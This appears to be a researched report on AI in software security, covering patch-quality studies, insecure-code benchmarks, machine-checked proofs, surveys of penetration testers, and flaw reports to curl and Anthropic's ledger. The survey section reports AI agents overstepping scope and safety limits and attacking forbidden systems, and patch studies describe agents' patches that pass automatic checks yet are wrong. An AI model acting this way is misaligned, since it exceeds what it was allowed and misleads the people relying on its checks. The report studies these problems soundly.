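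The researchers also varied what they told the models about the cause of the flaw and how to fix it. Clean fixes made up 15 percent of the patches when this information was wrong and 31 percent when it had been carefully checked. TechRadar reported 65 percent for good guidance in August, but 1Password now gives 31 percent. The difference matters for the "last few percent" argument because at 65 percent, an expert who had diagnosed the flaw could have left most of the remaining work to the model, but at 31 percent she still has to check the patch, and more than two out of three will not be clean fixes.

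The researchers deliberately picked difficult flaws, so the 26 percent does not apply to patches in general. No human programmers attempted the same fixes under the same conditions. Results also varied widely between flaws, so the number of patches makes the average look more precise than it is. If clean-fix rates vary between flaws with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (an invented figure), an average over six flaws has a margin of error of about ±21 points, compared with about ±1 point for 6,080 independent patches to 6,080 different flaws.

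The models also worked with default tool settings and cost limits, which critics told 1Password may have held them back. Anthropic, which made one of the two models, accepted the main point. It replied that models now write patches faster than anyone can verify them, that verification should include running the program, not only reading the code, and that experts should still do the final review.

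### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest centered on patches that software can test. Its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports the results of the final, in which seven teams' systems had to find and fix, without human help, vulnerabilities planted in real open-source projects. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent, and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37 percent and patched 25 percent.

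DARPA describes the 43 patches as 68 percent of the flaws the systems identified, but 43 is 68 percent of all 63 planted flaws and 80 percent of the 54 that the systems found. These totals combine the work of seven systems, so a company that ran only one of them should expect to find and patch fewer flaws. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11 of them. On average, a patch took 45 minutes and a task cost about $152.

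*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked the teams' work. To prove that a flaw was real, a system had to supply an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. A patch had to stop this while preserving the program's functions. In the semifinal, teams could submit patches only for flaws they had found themselves. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from all the teams, which is a much better check than using the input from a single report. In the mug shop example, a patch that rejected only an order of −1 would fail if another team had submitted an order of −2.

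A DARPA contest in 2016 had already shown the value of such checks. In an interview with Pandagle, *AI Runs Fast But Humans Steer*, David Brumley, whose team won, says the main lesson he took from the contest was "Don't break stuff". He says his team's system won because it could check its own work, while competitors deployed broken patches.

A patch can pass the automatic checks and still be incorrect. For *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), members of Team Atlanta, which won the 2025 final, gave ten combinations of agent program and model the same 63 flaws, each with an input that crashed the program and a record of the crash. An agent had up to three attempts. After each one, software checked whether the patched program compiled, passed the project's own tests and no longer crashed on that input, and sent any error message back to the agent. The researchers then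 read all 630 resulting patches by hand.

The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws (71 percent), compared with 33 for an agent that used a model from early 2025. But about 20 percent of the best agent's patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong, as were about 40 percent of the weakest agent's. These figures imply that roughly 56 of the best agent's patches passed the checks, and roughly 60 of the weakest agent's. Someone who relied on the checks would have seen almost no difference between the two agents and might have chosen the worse one.

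Team Atlanta found 145 of these deceptive patches and sorted their faults, sometimes placing a patch in more than one group.

| Fault | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke what the program does | 55 |
| Treated the symptom and left the cause | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Used an unsuitable function or type of data | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
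| Reviewers disagreed about whether the patch was right | 4 |

Several agents in the first group added a sensible check but also made the program skip work it should have gone on to do. Some in the second group enlarged the storage space that data had overflowed, when the actual fault was a miscalculated length.

Some of this judgement can be automated. When a model chose among several candidate patches for the same flaw, its choices matched or beat the best single agent in almost every trial, and three candidates were usually enough. The researchers think comparing patches makes a clumsy one easier to recognise. The model had no information about which patches were correct, so a user with no expertise could use the same method, though it helps only if at least one candidate is correct.

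The agents in this test did far better than the models in 1Password's, even though 1Password used newer models, so better models don't explain the gap. The 63 flaws in this test covered many kinds of software and were not selected for difficulty, and every agent had an input that reproduced the crash. The two groups of reviewers may also have applied different standards. With all these differences, the comparison can't show how much the crash inputs helped.

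Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026 that the finalists were using their systems to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source packages, but that work with critical infrastructure operators had barely begun.

### Code that works but is not secure

A programmer can also leave a flaw in new code, where no crash or bug report points to it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes to measure how often AI agents do this. They collected 186 features of open-source projects that human programmers had written with a vulnerability and later repaired. They removed each feature from its project and asked an agent to write it from a description of what it should do. The request included a general reminder to consider security but did not mention the vulnerability.

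Each result then went through functional tests, which check that the feature works, and security tests, which check that the old vulnerability has not come back. A program counts as secure only if it passes both, since a program that does nothing could pass the security tests.

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often, for 57 percent of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8 percent. About four out of five of its working solutions therefore contained a security flaw. One password-checking function gave the right answers but returned some of them too quickly, so an outsider who timed the responses could learn which usernames existed. Ordinary tests of the login page would not have revealed this, and few users would think to look for it.

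Scores have since risen a good deal. The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version of the benchmark with 200 tasks. The table combines results from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with later ones from *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026). The last column is the third divided by the second.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
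|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 (February 2026) | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 (April) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Cursor, Claude Fable 5 (June) | 72.6% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 (by September) | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The best security score rose from 14.5 percent at the end of February, for Cursor with GPT-5.3, to 37.4 percent in September. Even so, more than half of the best agent's working code still had the old vulnerability. The last column shows that Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 to set the latest record because more of its code worked, not because its working code was more often secure. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Fable 5 reached 29 percent in Cursor but only 19.6 percent in Claude Code.

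These scores exclude solutions that a model apparently remembered from training. If those solutions were included, Opus 5 would lead on security with 46.4 percent, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 41.3 percent. The lower scores are the better guide to new code, even though users don't care where a secure solution came from, because remembered fixes don't help with a feature that nobody has written before.

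Every task in the benchmark comes from a feature that a human programmer got wrong, so the original human versions would all score zero for security. The results therefore do not show that AI writes less secure code than people do, and agents would probably do better on a random selection of features. On the other hand, a pass means only that one known flaw is absent, and the solution may contain other vulnerabilities. The original tasks had an average of 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests.

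### Why function improves faster than security

Feature requests don't usually describe what an attacker might try, so the agent has to work out the security requirements and write tests for them. *SecureVibe* (2026) compared the records of agents that produced secure and insecure code, and found that those producing insecure code were less likely to plan for, implement or test unstated security requirements. Training agents to do these things improved both their security and functional scores.

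Reminders alone do much less. Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid in each task, and the share of secure solutions rose only from 11.8 to 15.1 percent. When the model instead had to choose the relevant weaknesses from a list before it started, 14.5 percent of solutions were secure, but the share that worked fell from 57 to 50 percent. The added focus on security seems to have made the model miss other requirements. A user without expertise could add the second instruction to any request, but at least with this model, she would have gained little security and lost some working code.

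A newer model can sometimes find the unstated requirement without an experienced reviewer supplying it. One task involved the page that displays the error log in Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The original version let anyone on the network read the log without logging in. Compagna describes how Fable 5.1 read the login and file-serving code, found that the obvious way of providing the log would skip the login check, and chose another way. It read for 38 turns before changing anything.

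But the user can't tell this solution from the ones that still have a flaw. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, calculates that Fable 5.1 produced secure solutions for about $10 each. Finding out which ones were secure meant having people read every solution, at an estimated cost of roughly $7,800. That is more than eleven times the $672 in model fees for the whole run. Haynes works for Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, but review would still be the larger expense even if the estimate were five times too high.

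### Confidence in insecure code

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, Stanford University, 2022) examined what users believe about their code, which benchmarks of agents don't show. Participants did security-related programming tasks either with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

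The second finding is direct evidence that the participants did not realize their code was worse. If they had known, they could have asked for help or held the code back.

The first finding is less certain than its fame suggests. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) compares it with an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people who wrote C code with an assistant produced only about 10 percent more security bugs than people without one. Perry and colleagues used five tasks in three programming languages, so the size of the effect may depend on the task. Both experiments used assistants far weaker than the agents of 2026, so the amount of insecure code they measured is weak evidence about current tools.

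The finding on confidence may have held up better because it concerns people as well as models. Users still judge code mainly by whether it works, and agents have become much better at writing code that works. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which three quarters of respondents used vibe coding, and 90 percent of those were satisfied with it. In another survey they cite, programmers with less than a year's experience were much more likely to be optimistic about vibe coding. Neither survey tested anyone's code. Repeating the Stanford experiment with a current agent would be more informative, particularly if participants also said which of their programs they would put into use.

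### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover the cases that tests miss. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company and its partner Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries of code that other programs use.

Machine-checked proofs used to be too expensive for almost all software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 team proved that its code does everything its specification requires, which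 is harder than proving that a program doesn't crash.

The proof checker rejects any proof with a faulty step, so nobody has to read the 180 million lines or trust the model that wrote them.

Claude started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that software turned these tests into formal statements for Claude to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude had to prove that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

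No amount of testing could establish this. There are about 10^48 possible 20-byte inputs, and a computer testing a million per second would need more than 10^34 years to try them all. According to OpenNET, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Attempting a proof exposes such bugs because a false statement has no proof, and the place where the attempt gets stuck often shows where the fault is.

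If such a proof shows that a patched program can't crash on any input, the patch has dealt with every variation of the reported crash, which replaying that crash can't show. But the proof doesn't show that the program still works. A program that rejects every input never crashes either, so the owner still needs functional tests or a proof that the program does what it should.

The guarantee is also limited to what the proof describes. It excludes parts of a library that the 239 test programs never reach. The proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors, and running on a model of Linux. Most laptops and servers use other processors. A library compiled for them consists of different instructions, so these proofs do not directly apply to it. Errors can also lie in the software that a verified program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes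 a version of the compression program zlib that had been formally verified with a tool called Lean. Its author tested the program with generated inputs and found a memory flaw in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the verified code needs to run.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the program. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this expertise, but they acknowledge what AI can do. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 express a program in formal terms, and got 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not answer whether the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not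 Verifiable*, is similarly optimistic about the method, but the words "formally verified" alone give him little confidence in a system, because people use them to mean very different things.

Anthropic's project avoided much of this difficulty by choosing to prove that code doesn't crash. Almost no program should crash, so nobody had to study each library's purpose to know that this was worth proving. Claude and Theorem reused the expertise in fuzz tests that people had already written, which determined what parts of each library the proofs would cover. Claude also proved that the Linux version of zlib follows a published standard, which defines correct behaviour, but most business software has no such document.

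In the mug shop, a proof that the program never crashes would not rule out the flaw, because an order for −1 mugs doesn't cause a crash. Someone would have to think of the property that no order can give a customer a credit, and then notice that returns are an exception. Pandagle's interview with Brumley includes a similar case, in which an app lets people buy a gift and send the recipient a link. If the buyer posts the link on social media, anyone can redeem the gift. The code does what its programmer intended, so only a person or model that understands what a gift is for will see the problem.

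A model can also propose the properties to prove, but the evidence on how well it does this is thin and already dated. When Zhao and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name the relevant weaknesses for each task, it listed about seven, although there was usually only one to find, and it missed at least a third of the relevant ones. Newer models would probably miss fewer. The owner may not need security training to judge the proposals. She knows better than any specialist whether a stranger should be able to redeem a customer's gift, but a person or a model has to ask her.

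## What security teams report, and what happens to AI findings

Security teams also use AI on real systems, where nobody has a list of the right answers. Surveys give some idea of how much these teams trust it, and public records show what happened to thousands of flaws after AI models found them.

### A survey of penetration testers

The researchers who ran the network experiment in *Beyond Automation* also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience and published the answers in November 2026. Their median experience was three years, and 62 percent worked in security. In the previous year, 159 of them had used AI in their testing. More than half of these users relied mainly on general coding agents such as Claude Code, and only 9 percent relied mainly on a chatbot, so most of their complaints are about tools newer than chatbots.

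Of the 159 users, 86.8 percent had to intervene, most of them only at key decision points, and 74.8 percent substantially verified the AI's output before building on it. Far more people used AI for an activity than thought it could do that activity with little or no checking.

| Activity | Use AI in more than a quarter of cases | Think AI can do it with little or no checking |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing vulnerabilities and choosing where to attack | 92.9% | 44.2% |
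| Extending an attack after getting in | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Verifying vulnerabilities and their impact | 79.5% | 36.8% |

This gap doesn't measure how often the AI is wrong, since a senior tester may give a junior colleague work every day and still check all of it. Also, 44 percent of testers say that AI can analyse vulnerabilities and choose a direction almost by itself, which is a large share.

The researchers then asked everyone to suppose that AI could do the whole technical job alone, and 85 percent said they would still keep people involved. Because the question assumes that the technical gap has closed, the answers mostly reflect concerns other than the last few percent. Their most common reasons were control of risk and safety boundaries (65.5 percent) and verification of results (53.5 percent). One respondent's team had slowed its move to full automation because the models could be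 very aggressive and hard to control, especially where a business had to keep running.

The complaints also depended on how much work people handed over. Each user could name up to two frequent problems.

| Problem | Help with single steps (18 people) | Separate subtasks (27) | Joint decisions (54) | Whole goals (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong technical judgements | 17% | 19% | 28% | 33% |
| Unreliable attack code | 39% | 37% | 39% | 18% |
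| Misreading the target or where to attack | 56% | 33% | 43% | 28% |
| Trouble with complex environments | 39% | 59% | 46% | 25% |
| Overstepping the scope or safety limits | 6% | 26% | 17% | 43% |
| Few or no problems | 6% | 0% | 6% | 15% |

People who asked for help with single steps complained most that the AI misread the target, while those who delegated whole goals complained most that it overstepped its limits. The second complaint fits the experiment, in which testers with AI made far more attempts on forbidden systems than testers without it.

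But complaints about wrong technical judgements doubled with more delegation, from 17 to 33 percent, although the 17 percent is only three people. An assistant that only suggests commands has little opportunity to exceed its scope, and respondents could give only two answers, so a new complaint about scope may have displaced an older one. Complaints about unreliable attack code were about half as common among people who delegated whole goals. Their agents may have repaired the code, or nobody may have been watching when it failed.

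The published figures imply that 23 percent of those who delegated whole goals never had to intervene, compared with 7 percent of the other users. The first group may have delegated more because their work was easier or their tools were better, so other testers who copied them might not get the same result.

The researchers asked what kept people from using AI more. The most common answer was resources and service (47.8 percent), which includes fees, quotas and slow responses. Doubts about capability and reliability came second (36.5 percent). Many testers would apparently use more AI if they could get more of it, which is close to Heelan's description of an industrialised task.

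All these answers are self-reported, and people may overstate how carefully they check, as players in Tang and colleagues' hacking contest apparently did. Respondents volunteered after hearing about the survey in security communities or from peers, so it probably over-represents people with a strong interest in AI. About 96 percent of responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, where the available models and regulations differ from those elsewhere.

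### Reverse engineers and security operations centres

Before their experiment with novices and experts, Basque and colleagues surveyed 153 reverse engineers in 2024 and 2025. About 68 percent found AI occasionally beneficial, 25 percent found it highly advantageous and 7 percent found it unhelpful. They used it mostly to summarise code (64 percent) and less often to look for vulnerabilities (17 percent). They liked its explanations and the scripts it wrote for their tools. But they said it often wasted their time with wrong or misleading answers, and did worse on code that was large, deliberately obscured or heavily mathematical.

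The researchers recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts and looked for people who had already used AI for this work, so people who had avoided it were unlikely to take part. Students made up 43 percent of the sample. Even in this sample, enthusiasm was only moderate. The two surveys asked different questions of different professions, so the gap between the 17 percent here and the 92.9 percent of penetration testers doesn't show that AI spread rapidly in between.

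A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *Beyond Automation* cites a 2026 study by Singh and colleagues, *LLMs in the SOC*, which found that SOC analysts used AI mainly to interpret what they saw and gather context, and made the decisions themselves. This caution makes sense because an analyst who wrongly dismisses an alarm may get no sign of the mistake.

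### AI reports to the curl project

curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, and Apple has included it in every version of macOS since 2001. The people who maintain it have to judge the security reports they receive, so the project has a record of results as well as opinions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly writes about the reports.

In May 2025, Stenberg complained that AI-written reports were swamping curl. *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting AI slop vulnerabilities* (Purdy, 2025) quotes him on how to recognise one: "it's always such a nice report". In a later talk, *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, he described long, elaborate reports of flaws that did not exist. Some named functions that the chatbot had made up. A maintainer had to disprove each report by hand.

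These reports looked competent but identified no real flaw. The senders may have known this. curl paid rewards for valid reports, so a person had almost nothing to lose by submitting a doubtful one and hoping to be paid. The project ended the rewards on February 1, 2026. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of February 12, 2026 reports that fewer submissions were arriving, but that AI slop had already reached the new inbox.

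By April, the problem had changed. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026 that reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate, and that their quality was high even though most were made with AI. His *Daniel's week* of April 18 called it a "high volume high quality flood". In late May, the project was getting more than one report a day, according to a post of his quoted by Willison (2026) in *26th May 2026*. He was working more than ever, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours.

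Most high-quality reports still did not identify a vulnerability. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of another of Stenberg's posts, the share of reports the project confirmed had recovered to about 15 or 16 percent. At one report a day, that is about one real vulnerability a week. Four batches from 2026 had similar or lower yields.

| Batch | Reports or issues | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
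|---|---|---|
| One week in April, mostly AI-assisted | 7 | 1 |
| Findings from Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 |
| A security engineer's week on curl, June | 22 | 1 at the time of writing |
| Reports from Anthropic, November | 34 | 6, with 9 undecided |

Stenberg wrote in April that many of the rejected reports described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. The AI had often found a real problem, but the maintainers had to decide whether it was a vulnerability, which depended on what the project promises its users.

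They had to do this work even when the sender was an expert. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026 says that an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported the 22 issues in the third row. That row has the lowest yield in the table, although a professional auditor may report minor problems on purpose.

The shift from invented flaws to credible reports doesn't show that skilled people had replaced unskilled ones, because Stenberg doesn't measure the senders' skill, and both the rewards and the models had changed in the meantime. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that models went from finding under 20 percent of the vulnerabilities in one academic test at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. Better evidence that the user matters comes from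 early 2026. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), Stenberg told a conference then that he was getting many poor reports, while also finding that AI tools could sometimes catch flaws that other tools had missed.

The maintainers eventually had to limit the flow of vulnerability reports, and in July they accepted none. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm from it but said it was too early to be sure. In early October, he announced that the next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities. One was only the third since 2021 that the project had rated high severity. He doesn't say whether AI helped to find it. If it did, that is a strong reason to keep reading the reports, even though about five in six come to nothing.

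### Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic has used its models to search for flaws in open-source software on a much larger scale. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) lists what had happened to the findings by November 2.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
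| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The number of findings drops most sharply at the steps that people have to do. Outside firms had reviewed only 17 percent of the candidates, and Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. It also had not yet reported some confirmed bugs, for lack of capacity. Maintainers had patched 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws they had been told about.

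VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The company, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings that accompanies the dashboard. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that the ledger lists another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. By these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws reported to them.

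The ledger shows much less progress than the dashboard. In September, the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). By November, the ledger had gained 15 fixes and the dashboard 208. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a patched flaw as one whose patch landed after the report was sent, but doesn't explain why the ledger marks so few as fixed.

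The share of fixes is also low partly because many of the reports are new. More than half of the reported flaws entered the ledger after early September, so many maintainers had probably had little time to fix them. In May, the dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 percent, according to a message on the Openwall (2026) mailing list. The share had doubled by November, even though the number of reports had more than tripled.

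Anthropic marks a ledger entry as a duplicate when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, and as withdrawn when it repeats a known issue. VulnCheck emphasizes the 1,654 duplicates but misreads them as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic delayed. The duplicates do show that the models created unnecessary work, some of which reached maintainers. Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws in November after discovering that many were duplicates.

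The ledger also leaves out what companies find in their own products. Anthropic wrote in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks, which had early access to Mythos Preview, contained over five times as many patches as usual. A company can assign staff to fix its own code, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

### Two meanings of a valid finding

The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, while curl's maintainers confirmed only 6 of the 25 Anthropic reports they had decided by November. Both figures can be right, because the firms check whether a bug is real, while curl's maintainers decide whether it is a vulnerability in curl. The firms' total also includes bugs that were already known and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix. VulnCheck links the curl reports to Anthropic's newer scanning service, which leaves validation to maintainers,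 so the firms' rate may not apply to those reports.

Severity ratings differ in a similar way. Garrity found that, among ledger entries with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Yet in Anthropic's earlier test, hired professionals mostly agreed with the model's ratings. Maintainers know how people use their software, and may see that an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code.

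Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look serious, which probably widens this gap because the reported set will contain many flaws that the model overrated and few that it underrated. A fairer comparison would have maintainers rate a random sample of the findings.

Checking findings before reporting them seems to help, but it limits how many a team can send. KIberblick, a German website that runs its own AI search for vulnerabilities, says in *Glasswing* (2026) that it checks every finding and supplies reproducible evidence. It had reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers had fixed 80 percent of them. This is the site's own figure, and its projects may have been easier to deal with than Anthropic's 680.

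In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, an article from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, Czarniak (2026) advises companies to avoid a flood of findings by not pointing agents at all their code. The article recommends saving intensive searches for important components where a crash can prove that a flaw is real. This lets companies check those findings automatically, but it leaves more of the other flaws for people to find.

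AI could also write the patches, but AI-written patches have faults, so someone would have to review them too. The queue would then move from confirming flaws to checking fixes.

### How many flaws attackers exploit

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by November 13, more than double the total for 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit had remained at about 1.4 percent. If that share applies to those recorded in 2026, attackers would exploit roughly 1,400 of them.

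Attackers never try to use most recorded flaws, so 1.4 percent is not their success rate. Many flaws affect obscure products or give an intruder nothing useful, and maintainers fix others before anyone attacks. The figure can't show how often attempted exploits fail, or whether the attacker's lack of expertise is the cause.

If the share of flaws that were exploited stayed at 1.4 percent while the total doubled, the number exploited also doubled. Other sources show smaller increases. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37 percent. In a narrower count, Google's researchers recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At that pace, the annual number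 would rise by about two thirds.

These sources use different lists, and a flaw can be added to a list years after its discovery. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, does not calculate exploited flaws as a share of recorded ones. Its stated reason is that records have increased partly because more organisations are now allowed to issue the identifiers, which has no effect on what attackers do.

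Flaws found by AI appear no more dangerous than others so far. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's estimate that attackers had exploited about 1 percent of the flaws found by AI. In November, VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic, of which attackers had exploited 2. A rate of 1.4 percent would produce about six on average, but two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in 20. Many of these flaws are also recent, so attackers have had less time to use them.

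Because so few flaws are ever exploited, it matters more which ones defenders fix first. A company with 1,000 unpatched flaws might have only 14 that anyone ever exploits, and it can't know for certain which ones. A longer list from an AI scanner does little for a small firm unless the firm also knows where to start.

### Do attackers already have the missing expertise?

In May 2026, several companies with early access to Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 said the models worked best with experienced security researchers, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. Cisco wrote that a frontier model's claims about vulnerabilities are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with the new models, compared with 5 to 10 in a normal month, but about 30 percent of the models' findings were false.

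Lee Klarich, the company's chief product officer, told Axios that attackers would not face the same learning curve, because understanding how to exploit software "is the expertise of attackers". If he is right, the "last few percent" problem holds back defenders more than attackers, at least until defenders learn to use the models well. His company sells defences, so it benefits if customers believe him.

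The penetration testers in the *Beyond Automation* survey are the best available stand-ins for skilled attackers, since they break into systems themselves. Most still intervene in the AI's work and verify its output. This supports Klarich's assumption that knowledge of attacks remains useful, and people who already have it can supply it. But neither survey included criminals or compared attackers with defenders.

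Klarich's claim doesn't apply to attackers who lack that knowledge. The attacker who got through 600 firewalls couldn't repair a failed exploit, and public tools may not be a reliable substitute. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that fake AI-written proofs of concept are now common for prominent vulnerabilities. The most common reason VulnCheck's reviewers reject an online repository is that it contains no exploit code. Amateurs who collect such tools have to tell real ones from fakes, as curl's maintainers do with bug reports, but are less able to do it.

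Criminals avoid some of the work that testers described. They have no agreed scope and no client who needs an accurate report, and they are unlikely to follow the data and compliance rules that limit AI use for a third of the surveyed users. But more than half of the respondents who would keep people involved cited verification, and 41 percent cited attack decisions and understanding the environment. Attackers also have to do this work unless their AI agent can do it for them.

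Defenders also have knowledge that attackers lack. Palo Alto Networks' false positive rate fell as the company trained the model on the environment it was searching, which would be hard for an outsider. Czarniak warns that giving a model a company's internal documents is only a partial remedy, because the documents are often out of date or contradict each other. Someone who knows the systems still has to notice when the documents are wrong.

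The curl case suggests that defenders may struggle more with the amount of work than with any learning curve. Stenberg and his colleagues know their code very well, and the reports still overwhelmed them. If each AI finding independently has a 15.5 percent chance of being a real vulnerability, an attacker with ten findings has an 81 percent chance of having at least one. The attacker can ignore the rest, while the maintainers have to examine all ten. But most of curl's confirmed flaws are minor, so the attacker may have to go through many more findings before reaching one worth using.
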